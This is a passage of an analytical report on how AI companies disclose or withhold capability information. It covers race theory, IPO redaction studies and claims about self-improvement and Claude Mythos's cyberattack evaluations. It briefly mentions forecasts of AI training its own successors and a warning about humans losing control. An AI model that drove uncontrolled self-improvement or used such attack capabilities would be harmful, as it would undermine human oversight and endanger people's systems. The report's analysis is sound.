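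| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but AI companies can't choose it because they test their own models. They can only choose between the last two columns. Openness is less safe in the first row, makes no difference in the second and is safer in the third, where the teams care less about losing.

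In this model the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) include luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. If d is 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 98% of the time when m is 20. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when m is high. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, the threshold is m = 6, where a state leading by 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Below that threshold, states that discover they are far apart compete less, and those that are close gain too little from cutting corners.

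Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be decisive when a technology improves on an existing one and the path is clear. Training a larger version of a known model fits that description, but searching for a new method depends more on luck, so it is hard to say which case describes AI.

It is also unsettled how a follower behaves once it knows it is behind. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that isn't very capable doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states the opposite result.

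Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with Cold War cases, one of which suggests that hype can backfire. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Soviet leadership hoped at the time that the United States would give up the race, but it offered no proof of the claim. Believing that it was behind, the United States built faster, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The Soviets did demonstrate a real capability in 1957 by launching Sputnik, the first satellite, but the Americans were close behind and launched their own within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race. The researchers picked these cases to fit the theory, and each has other possible explanations.

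Secrecy can provoke rivals too. The United States pressed on with the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. If an AI company is known to keep its best models private, rivals may likewise overestimate them.

### What AI companies did when rivals showed their progress

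Industry events are weak evidence of how a company's apparent progress affects its rivals. We can't observe what rivals would have done without a given announcement, and companies usually have several reasons for what they do next. The public record also overrepresents companies that sped up, because their product launches are visible, while companies that decide not to compete rarely say so.

Anthropic once acted on the belief that a visible lead provokes rivals. In the summer of 2022, it had about 50 people and a working chatbot, according to Singh's *Anthropic*. Some employees worried that releasing the chatbot would make other companies rush out their own with less testing, and Amodei shared enough of that fear to hold it back. On a podcast in February 2026, he said Anthropic feared the release would "kick off an arms race", NDTV reports. He also called the decision "very commercially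 expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the race began anyway. Anthropic's restraint had delayed it by a few months at most. A delay of about that length is to be expected when several companies are close to the same result. If two other companies each have a 10% chance every month of releasing something similar, holding back delays the first release by about five months on average.

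The companies best placed to respond may already have known that such a chatbot was possible, either because they had seen Claude or because they had similar models of their own. Amodei said on the podcast that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". Two years after the decision, he told *Time* that it was probably right, but nobody can know what would have happened if Claude had come first.

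Anthropic formally introduced Claude in March 2023. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company had begun deploying the model once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. One reader, in *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, took this to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead. By then rivals could learn little from a release about what was possible, but they could see that another competitor was close. In the patent-race models, that is when companies work hardest.

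Google's reaction to ChatGPT is better evidence of provocation. Google had shown its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not put it on general release. Three weeks after ChatGPT came out, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in February 2023 Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard. Google already knew that chatbots could work, so it learned more from ChatGPT about demand than about the technology. The speed of the response also suggests that Google was rushing out technology it already had, much like the companies in Kim and Poggi's model. OpenAI's modest description of ChatGPT as a "research preview" did not prevent this reaction.

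In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek, a follower in AI, surprised the leaders by releasing R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public one at step-by-step reasoning. A week later, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. Altman promised to bring some releases forward, and OpenAI launched its o3-mini model on 31 January, 11 days after R1. But he had said three days before R1 appeared that o3-mini was about two weeks away, so R1 may not have sped it up. OpenAI's decision in February to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as DeepSeek already did with R1, is more likely to have been a reaction. Even a clear reaction would be hard to interpret, because DeepSeek had also published the model and an account of how it was trained. Rivals could learn from the method as well as from the news that they had a close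 competitor.

The competing products that followed Claude Code in 2026 were a response to something customers could already use. Unreleased models are harder to judge. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*), but it is unclear whether this slowed anyone down.

On 30 November, Anthropic gave its rivals a reason to expect its lead to be smaller. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, until at least January because of safety and security concerns. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, but a company gives up much less by endorsing rules than by delaying its own training.

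If a rival is 12 weeks behind and keeps to its schedule, a six-week delay halves the gap. In Harris and Vickers' theory, a smaller gap makes both companies work harder, so a voluntary delay could speed rivals up. A law that applied to everyone would avoid this problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" and also asked Congress for AI rules.

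Warnings about danger may not slow rivals either. In the basic model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the danger ends when companies stop advancing, and a higher risk at every level of technology shortens the race. If the danger persists after they stop, a higher risk prolongs the race, because companies already facing severe risk have little left to protect. They stop only if going further would make the risk grow fast enough. A rival might therefore stop if persuaded that the next model would be far more dangerous, but carry on if persuaded only that today's models are already very dangerous.

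## How have companies in other industries handled the same conflict?

For decades, drug developers and software makers have had to impress investors without informing rivals. There are enough of these companies for economists to compare those that disclosed information with those that withheld it. The comparisons rarely isolate the effect of secrecy, because companies choose what to hide, but they give rough estimates of its financial cost, which theory alone can't provide.

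### Blacking out the contracts

A US company that sells shares to the public has to file its important contracts, but it can redact details that would help competitors, such as prices, specifications, deadlines and milestone payments. In *Redacting proprietary information at the initial public offering* (2016), Boone, Floros and Johnson studied 2,199 companies that went public between 1996 and 2011 and found that nearly 40% did this. In a summary under the same title, Boone (2016) describes the companies that redacted as younger, backed by venture capital, spending more on research and working in more competitive industries.

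Redaction was expensive. Shares in a new offering usually rise on their first day of trading, which means the company could have sold them for more. The average rise was about 21%, and redaction added roughly seven percentage points after the researchers allowed for other influences. On a $100 million offering, that is another $7 million that went to the first buyers and might have gone to the company. Redacting companies also took 13 days longer to go public, and their share prices were unusually volatile for three years.

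Investors seem to have been too suspicious. Over those three years the redacting companies were more profitable than others in their industries, and their sales grew faster. Their owners behaved as if they expected this. They sold a smaller part of the company at the offering, raised more money later and were slow to sell their own shares. These choices make sense for owners who think the market is undervaluing their company, and they also reassure investors that the redactions aren't hiding bad news.

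The later success doesn't show that secrecy helped, because companies with unusually good contracts have more to hide and would probably have done well anyway.

In *Redacted Disclosure*, Verrecchia and Weber (2006) measured how redacting material contracts affected day-to-day trading in a company's shares. Dealers buy shares for slightly less than they sell them for, and part of that gap protects them against customers who know more than they do. That part was larger when companies redacted. The shares also traded less often, and smaller orders were enough to move the price. Shareholders bear these costs, since investors may pay less for shares that are harder to sell.

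Companies redacted more when they were in competitive industries or losing money, and less when they issued long-term debt. The link with losses is hard to interpret because some of these companies may have been hiding bad deals, but young research companies also tend to lose money and have real secrets. Investors who see a blacked-out clause can't easily tell which explanation applies either, much as in Wagenhofer's theory, where the strongest and weakest companies both stay silent.

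A rule change in 2019 reduced the SEC's oversight of redactions. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) found that companies then redacted more often and that trading by insiders became more pronounced. Redacted details are supposed to be immaterial to investors, but insiders would have little reason to trade on immaterial details. However, the pandemic began within a year of the rule change, so a simple before-and-after comparison could confuse the effects of the two.

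Barth, Landsman and colleagues doubt that a company can make up for redactions by telling investors more about its earnings, especially when the redactions are in research and licensing contracts. They think earnings figures may not be specific enough to replace the missing terms.

### What biotechnology companies tell investors

A young biotechnology company has little to show investors except its research. *The Valuation of Biotech IPOs* (Guo, Lev and Zhou, 2005) examined 122 biotech companies that went public between 1991 and 2000. The median company had $11 million in assets and just over $1 million in annual revenue, and only six made a profit. On average, each had eight products in development, and patents covered about 60% of those products.

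These companies disclosed a lot about their products, and their shares rose only 13% on the first day, compared with nearly 20% for all new offerings. Guo and colleagues think the disclosure explains the difference, because buyers who know more don't need such a large discount. But the comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the two groups. Underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, had also cut the offer price by an average of 11% from the middle of the range they first proposed, which may have left less room for a discount.

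How much a company discloses depends partly on how well it can protect itself from rivals. In *Competitive Costs of Disclosure by Biotech IPOs*, Guo, Lev and Zhou (2004) linked the amount of product information in a prospectus to the stage of development, the availability of patents and venture capital backing. A patent makes disclosure less risky because a rival that reads about a protected drug still can't sell it.

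The same study found less disclosure where the existing owners kept a larger share of the company. These owners may not have to explain as much because keeping their shares already shows confidence. Or they may care less about the share price on the day of the offering and more about keeping the company's lead. Companies that disclosed more also had less volatile shares and smaller gaps between dealers' buying and selling prices, but this may be because companies that are easier to value find it easier to disclose.

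A company can reveal a secret and still not get a fair price for it, because investors don't always understand what they read. In the 2005 paper, investors marked young companies down for having alliances with larger drug companies, apparently because they thought the young companies had given away too much. Over the next three years the alliances added value, while companies with patents did worse than investors had expected.

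*Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) found that drug companies in more competitive markets were less likely to publish the results of their clinical trials. Kao attributes this to fear that rivals would use the knowledge.

A US law passed in 2007 took away much of this choice by requiring companies to publish detailed trial results. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) separated the law's effect from other trends by comparing drug developers that had more information available to them before the law with those that had less. After the law, companies suspended more of their current projects and started fewer new ones, mainly because they could now see where others had failed. The effect was stronger at companies that were short of money.

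Drug companies can benefit from news of a rival's failures as well as its successes, because learning of a failure can save them years on a drug that wouldn't have worked. A company therefore has reason to hide its failures from both competitors and investors.

### Filing in private first

Companies going public used to have to show competitors their accounts before they knew whether the offering would succeed. Between 1985 and 2000, they withdrew about one in five offerings after filing, when competitors could already read the documents.

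The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 changed this for companies with annual revenue below $1 billion. They could send the SEC a confidential draft and sound out large investors, and they didn't have to publish the document until 21 days before starting their formal sales tour. If investors weren't interested, the company could drop the offering without having told its rivals anything.

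Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), in *The JOBS Act and IPO volume*, estimate that the law led to 21 more IPOs a year, a 25% increase. US IPOs rose by 50% in the two years after the law, compared with 14% in five other rich countries. Filings by companies small enough to benefit rose by 48%, while those by larger companies fell by 7%. IPOs rose from 63 to 112 among companies that spent money on research, but only from 59 to 66 among those that didn't, which suggests that the chance to keep secrets mattered.

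Most of the law's estimated effect comes from biotechnology and drug companies, which made about 50 more offerings in the two years after the law than in the two years before. Dambra and colleagues attributed a third of that increase to rising markets and the rest, about four offerings a quarter, to the law. All other industries together contributed just over one offering a quarter. Biotechnology shares rose by 84% in this period, and if the researchers didn't fully account for that boom, their estimate overstates the law's effect. They also call it puzzling that technology companies, which presumably have a lot of information to keep confidential, showed no such effect.

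Cheng (2015), in *Going Public Privately*, tried to separate the effect of confidential filing from that of the law's other provisions and found a much larger increase in offerings, 54%. Because the two studies of this law differ so much, neither figure deserves much confidence.

*The Jobs Act Did Not Raise IPO Underpricing*, by Even-Tov, Patatoukas and Yoon, shows how a rising market can mislead. Earlier researchers had noticed that first-day price rises grew after the JOBS Act and blamed the reduced disclosure it allowed. The average rise did grow from 13.5% to 20.2% among companies the law covered, but it also grew from 6.4% to 13.0% among larger companies, which the law didn't cover. There were only 95 of these larger companies, but the nearly identical increase makes it hard to blame the law.

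By the end of 2015, 95% of eligible companies in the same study were filing confidentially. They may have wanted to avoid lawsuits as well as keep information from rivals. According to researchers featured in Knowledge at Wharton, a company about to go public is a tempting target for lawsuits because it will often pay to settle them quickly. Filing confidentially makes it less conspicuous. In 2017, the SEC extended confidential filing to companies of every size.

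### Announcing products that aren't ready

Software companies became known for vaporware, the industry's term for products announced long before they can be delivered. In 2001, Bayus, Jain and Rao studied 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% were more than three months late. They concluded that some companies had used vaporware deliberately to discourage competitors from developing their own products.

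It is hard to prove from a missed release date that a company meant to mislead. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 US software projects by the Standish Group, a research company, 84% ran late, went over budget or lacked planned features, and more than 30% were never finished. At those rates, honest optimism would produce plenty of vaporware. Evidence that companies use vaporware to deter competitors has to come from patterns across many companies, and it can't show whether any particular company was bluffing.

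Bluffing about a release date also costs a listed company market value if it misses the date. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) looked at 101 companies that had missed the date for a new product. Admitting the delay cost them 5.25% of their market value on average, or about $119 million each. A private company has no daily share price, so a missed date may not cost it anything until it next needs money.

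### A few very large companies

Most of these results are averages over hundreds of small companies, so they are weak evidence of what one very large company will do. An estimate of how many extra companies go public is no use for an industry where only two or three might.

Confidential filing is still valuable to a large company. It kept Anthropic's prospectus from OpenAI for nearly five months, and OpenAI's own draft remains private. But while a small drug company can file and withdraw without anybody noticing, OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing made headlines.

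Redaction would probably be affordable too. If it added seven percentage points to the first-day rise on an offering the size of Anthropic's, it would cost about $5.7 billion. That is only about 0.3% of what the company was worth at the end of its first day of trading, because it sold such a small share of itself. The cost might be even lower, since big investors study a company like Anthropic far more closely than they did most of the 2,199 companies in Boone and colleagues' sample.

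Redaction hides contract terms, but an AI company's most valuable secrets are more likely to be its training methods and internal models. Even chip contracts are only partly protected, since blacking out a price hides it from OpenAI but not from Google and SpaceX, the rivals that are also the suppliers charging that price.

Biotechnology looks like the closest comparison, since investors there also fund research that may fail, but it would be a mistake to expect AI companies to be as open as drug companies. Drug companies can disclose so much partly because they have patents and because regulators divide drug development into stages that every investor recognises. Guo and colleagues' 2005 sample included only companies whose products fitted those stages. AI companies rely more on secrecy than on patents to protect their training methods, and no regulator certifies a model's progress through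 comparable stages.

The evidence on how the number of competitors affects secrecy is mixed. Boone and colleagues, Verrecchia and Weber, and Kao all found more secrecy in more competitive industries, where many companies could use what they learned. Dambra and colleagues assumed that disclosure does the most harm in concentrated industries, where a few companies have large profits to protect, and found that the JOBS Act drew in more companies from those industries. Frontier AI has only a few companies, but they compete fiercely and nearly all have the money and staff to act quickly on what they learn about each other, so both reasons for secrecy apply.

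## How do capability claims bring in money, staff and government support?

AI companies tell investors that their lead is large and growing, and tell governments that it is real but that China could soon close it. Both claims can be true, but a company with much less to show would have reason to make them too, so judging them depends on the details.

### Telling investors

In spring 2023, Anthropic had just introduced Claude and was well behind OpenAI. It told investors that it planned to overtake OpenAI within a few years, according to a summary of its pitch in The Neuron's newsletter *Anthropic wants how much $$!?*. It said it would spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model called Claude-Next, which would be ten times better than anything then available, and that it might need up to $5 billion in total over two or three years.

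Nobody could have checked the claim "ten times better" because it had no unit. The budget was specific but far too low for the race that followed, as Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by mid-2026. The boldest part of the pitch came true, at least by valuation, when Anthropic became the most valuable AI company in May 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Investors who believed the pitch did very well, though no plan could have proved in 2023 that it would work.

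In late May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and promised to release its strongest model more widely within weeks, according to Fortune (2026). On 4 June, three days after confidentially filing to go public, it published *When AI builds itself*. *When AI builds itself* argued that Anthropic's models were already speeding up their own development and might be heading for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human involvement. It included internal figures to support this, along with reasons to discount them.

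| What Anthropic reported | What it added |
| --- | --- |
| Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025 | Executives had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they were counting scripts and experimental code |
| The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024 | This almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
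| Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months | Another copy of Claude decided what counted as success |
| Claude made a small training program run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster | The result depends on how inefficient the original program is, and real training runs would not speed up this much |
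| At 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Claude suggested a better next step 64% of the time | At 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, it did so only about 20% of the time |

A careful reader could get a fair picture from this, but the 20% appears only in a footnote, and Nolan's article repeats the eightfold increase without Anthropic's warning about it. The post is also slightly inconsistent. Its introduction compares output in 2026 with output from 2021 to 2025, while a later passage compares it with 2024 alone. Output was flat until 2024 and then rose, so the increase can't be exactly eightfold in both comparisons, although rounding may hide the difference.

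Nolan reports that some observers suspected Anthropic of timing the post to stir up interest in its shares. The timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic had been building up to the post for at least a month. On 7 May it had published a research agenda describing early signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and its co-founder Jack Clark had just put the chance of a model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This buildup doesn't rule out the suspected motive, however, since companies also spend months preparing to go public.

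On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) began marketing 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, transcribed the video it made for investors. In it, co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train an equally good model with fewer chips. A fourfold multiplier cuts the computing power needed from 100 units to 25, and a second fourfold multiplier would cut it to about 6. Brown expected Claude to find such multipliers entirely by itself one day, which would make them come faster and faster.

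In June, Anthropic had warned that this process could increase the risk of humans losing control of AI. The warning and the pitch are compatible, since a technology can be both profitable and dangerous. Both rest on the same forecast, so a reader who finds it far-fetched has reason to discount both.

It is hard to say how much money such claims bring in. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range it had first proposed, and they opened at $111.50, according to CBS News. But its quarterly revenue had grown from about $4.8 billion at the start of the year to $16.8 billion by the autumn, and that growth would have raised the price whatever investors thought of self-improvement.

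### Telling recruits

AI researchers are harder to fool than most investors, and many have friends at rival companies. In 2025, Meta had to recruit them without being able to show that it was ahead of its rivals, because its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that April. In June its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "coming into sight", and set up a laboratory to build it. He promised each of its researchers more computing power than they could get anywhere else.

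Meta also offered money. Altman, who was competing for the same people, said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta executives replied that he was exaggerating how widely the company made such offers. Within weeks, *Wired* reported that two of Meta's new recruits had already gone back to OpenAI.

In a public letter on 30 July, the day Meta announced its quarterly results, Zuckerberg wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves. He gave no measurements or examples. A researcher considering a job at Meta could ask for some at the interview, but shareholders had only the letter. Both had better evidence for Meta's promise of computing power, because the company was visibly spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres.

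Evidence of rapid progress may appeal to investors without making a company more attractive to work for. Anthropic's June post quotes an employee who felt that "nothing I do matters" on days when everything worked well, because the models already did it all better and faster than the employee ever would.

### Telling governments

In March 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI policy. OpenAI replied that America was ahead in AI but that DeepSeek had shown the lead was narrow and shrinking. Its requests included protection from state AI laws and the freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and it argued that China would win if Chinese developers had data that American companies couldn't use. In May, Altman told a Senate committee that it was hard to say how far ahead America was, but that the lead was probably small.

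When companies seek government support, a narrow lead is the most useful kind to describe. If American companies were far ahead, they wouldn't need help, and if they were far behind, helping them might look like a waste of money. Investors prefer to hear about a long lead. Less than three weeks after sending its policy advice, OpenAI announced that it was raising $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Both messages could be true, because a company can be well ahead of its American rivals while the country is only just ahead of China. But DeepSeek also competed with OpenAI, so the narrow lead described in the policy paper mattered to investors too.

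In its own advice that month, Anthropic forecast AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, and asked for stricter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. In November 2026, in a statement that Willison quotes, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. Alpöge had worked with Claude to find the proof and to write it in a form that a computer can check. This is only one field, but the forecast now looks much less extravagant.

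Statements about Chinese progress can also hurt the company that makes them. In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on attacks that take full control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of trials, Willison notes, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release five months earlier. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, never succeeded. The result supports Anthropic's case for export controls, but it also showed investors that a free model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on this test.

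AI self-improvement has also become part of the lobbying. Anthropic planned to raise it with lawmakers in the months after its June post, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). It is hard to tell whether such arguments win support, because officials worried about China had their own reasons to favour American AI companies.

### Are warnings a form of advertising?

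On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools.

In Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, Altman calls this "fear-based marketing" and compares it to building a bomb and then selling bomb shelters for $100 million to customers of the company's choosing. Altman heads OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so he had an obvious interest in saying this. In 2019 OpenAI itself held back the full version of a language model, GPT-2, for nine months because people might misuse it.

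Other critics had less at stake. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objected that Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing turned off. Sandboxing limits the damage an attacker can do after breaking into a program, so real attacks would be harder. He also thought that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work and that the progress was incremental. He felt that "we were played". In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Newport noted that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which he considered solid but not alarming progress. The security researcher Bruce Schneier went further in an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, arguing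 that many smaller models were just as capable.

The best independent evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had early access to Mythos Preview and had run the same kinds of test on other models since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73% on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, and did so in three of ten attempts.

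Both sides can find support in that simulation. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, which looks incremental. But getting halfway does not give an attacker control of the network, and small improvements at each step compound. If a model has a 90% chance of success at each step, it finishes all 32 in about 3% of attempts. At 96%, it finishes in about 27%. Real models can go back and retry, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how steady progress on a benchmark can produce a sudden change in what a model can do.

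The institute's results leave Marcus's first objection open. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but that nobody could yet say how it would do against good defences. The institute also didn't try to count the flaws Anthropic had reported.

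Schneier's point about smaller models is weaker than it sounds. Much of the evidence for it came from AISLE, a security company, which showed the models code that contained known flaws, a much easier task than searching an entire operating system for them. AISLE didn't report how often the same models raised false alarms. Like the frontier AI companies, it also has a commercial interest in its claims, because its business depends on customers believing that they don't need the largest models.

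Later tests mostly supported Anthropic's claim, but its lead over OpenAI was smaller than the drama of April might have suggested. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and another simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute had estimated in February that these abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both well exceeded that trend (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*).

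This doesn't show why Anthropic made the announcement, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that judging the company's motives was never the institute's task. For most purposes the motives don't matter much, since a claim can serve the company and still be true. But the incentive does affect how much weight the claim deserves on its own. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the company would issue a warning 90% of the time if it was and 60% of the time if it wasn't. The warning should then raise the reader's estimate only to 60%. If the model goes on to pass an independent test that 70% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones would pass, the estimate rises much further, to about 91%.

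People who do care about motives can look at what a warning costs the company. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview from most customers, and Willison and others could not try a general-release model of that class until June, when Nolan (2026) reported the launch of Claude Fable 5. The loss may have been smaller than it looks, because Anthropic might not have had enough chips to serve everyone and a two-month wait can make customers keener. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a forum post that criticises the coverage of Mythos, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin's remark that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months. A company growing that fast had little need for a publicity stunt, but Anthropic stood to gain more than usual from one because it had a share sale coming.

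Critics also accuse companies of using warnings to get rules that hold back their rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", which the company denies. Its critics can point out that it called for the option of an industry-wide pause only four months after dropping a promise not to train any model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors continued wouldn't help anyone. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), proposed that a company that wants AI to slow down and has the best model should let everyone use it except its own frontier researchers, so that the frontier stops moving.

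Anthropic doesn't meet Howard's standard, but it has since delayed training its next model, a greater sacrifice than issuing a warning. The advertising theory also doesn't easily explain the company's prospectus. Frightening claims should have been most useful there if they sold shares, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays the danger down.

### Did Mythos make Anthropic's staff four times as productive?

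In March 2026, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams answered a poll about how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic published this figure when it announced the model and again in its June post.

A literal fourfold gain in employee productivity would be extraordinary. On the natural reading, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic would do just as well if it gave up AI tools and all its employees worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood, an AI safety research group, calls this serial labour acceleration. Its own low-confidence guess was that the acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55 times. If it came to believe the gain was truly fourfold, it would expect AI to automate coding in about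 1.3 years instead of 4.

Faster staff don't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments also need chips. Redwood uses a rough formula:

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, staff who work four times as fast make research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood guesses that staff work 1.55 times as fast, which would make overall progress only about 1.18 times as fast. This is close to the total speed-up of 15% to 20% from coding models that Amodei estimated on a podcast in February, before Mythos came out.

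Redwood is unsure of the 0.55 exponent and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a true fourfold gain would make progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

Anthropic drew a much more modest conclusion from the poll. It estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times the gain its staff reported, or roughly 40 times the output per person. Redwood's formula puts the requirement at only about 5.3 times, and would match Anthropic's estimate if its exponent were about 0.25. Either Anthropic thinks a shortage of chips limits research even more than Redwood thinks it does, or it doesn't take its staff's "four times" entirely literally. Redwood asked the company which explanation is correct.

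Honest people can easily overestimate how much a model speeds up their work. If a researcher spends half the week coding and the model makes only that work ten times faster, the whole week's work takes 55% as long, an overall speedup of about 1.8 times. The researcher may still report a tenfold speedup after seeing a day of coding shrink to an hour.

People also use AI for jobs they would never have done by hand. If a researcher builds four analysis tools in a week but would otherwise have built only the most useful one, output has quadrupled while its value has risen less than fourfold. Anthropic tried to account for this by asking only about the kinds of projects its staff would have worked on anyway, but those projects could still include extra work that staff wouldn't have done without AI.

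The way the poll was run also limits confidence in its result. It was an informal, voluntary poll on the company's messaging system. Respondents chose from a list of options instead of giving a number, and the instructions included an example of a 1.25-fold gain, which might have lowered their answers. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, which would have raised the result. Anthropic wrote in June that the true gain was probably somewhat lower than the poll result, and cited research by the evaluator METR showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

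A staff survey is better at showing change than at measuring a level, because if the same people answer the same question every few months, their errors might stay roughly constant. Anthropic's figures don't quite allow this comparison. Only 16 people answered its survey about Opus 4.6, published in February, and their estimates ran from 1.3 to 8 times, with a median of 2. The doubling to 4 with Mythos could reflect a better model, a different group of people or a different question.

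Redwood wanted Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent on it, and to give the considered estimates of senior staff such as Kaplan. It preferred answers from employees who had thought hard about what a speed-up means to answers from a representative sample. Ideally, it wanted an outside group to run the survey at several companies. Anthropic published more about its method later in April, but outsiders still can't repeat the survey.

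### Telling hype from accurate good news

Readers can judge a claim by whether it was specific, whether anyone outside the company could check it, and whether later evidence supported it. The claims in this section vary widely on these criteria.

| Claim | Was it specific? | Could outsiders check it? | Has later evidence borne it out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic will build a model ten times better (2023) | No | No | Impossible to say |
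| Meta sees glimpses of self-improvement (2025) | No | No | Impossible to say |
| Mythos Preview is a big advance in hacking ability (2026) | Yes, with test results | Yes, if given access | Yes, against weakly defended systems |
| Claude writes over 80% of merged code (2026) | Yes | Only with access to the codebase | Nothing published contradicts it |
| Staff produce four times as much (2026) | A number, but with an unclear meaning | No | Doubtful on the natural reading |
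| There is a 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 (2026) | Mostly | Not yet | Too early |

A specific claim can still be a poor measure of what people want to know. Willison notes that Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. Anyone with access could verify those numbers, but they don't show that the company was doing twelve times as much useful work.

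A wild promise that happens to come true was still hype when the company made it. Likewise, Clark's 60% forecast won't have been unreasonable just because no model has fully trained its successor by 2029, since someone who gives accurate 60% forecasts is wrong four times in ten. Judging Clark would require a series of such forecasts, and agreement beforehand on whether a model has "fully" trained its successor if people still chose the goal and paid for the chips.

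## What have AI companies withheld or played down, and why?

Withheld information is harder to detect than an exaggerated claim, which stays on the record where people can check it later. Outsiders usually find out about it only when the company decides to tell them or an employee talks, so the known cases overrepresent secrets that companies no longer needed to keep.

### Chips, code and missing details

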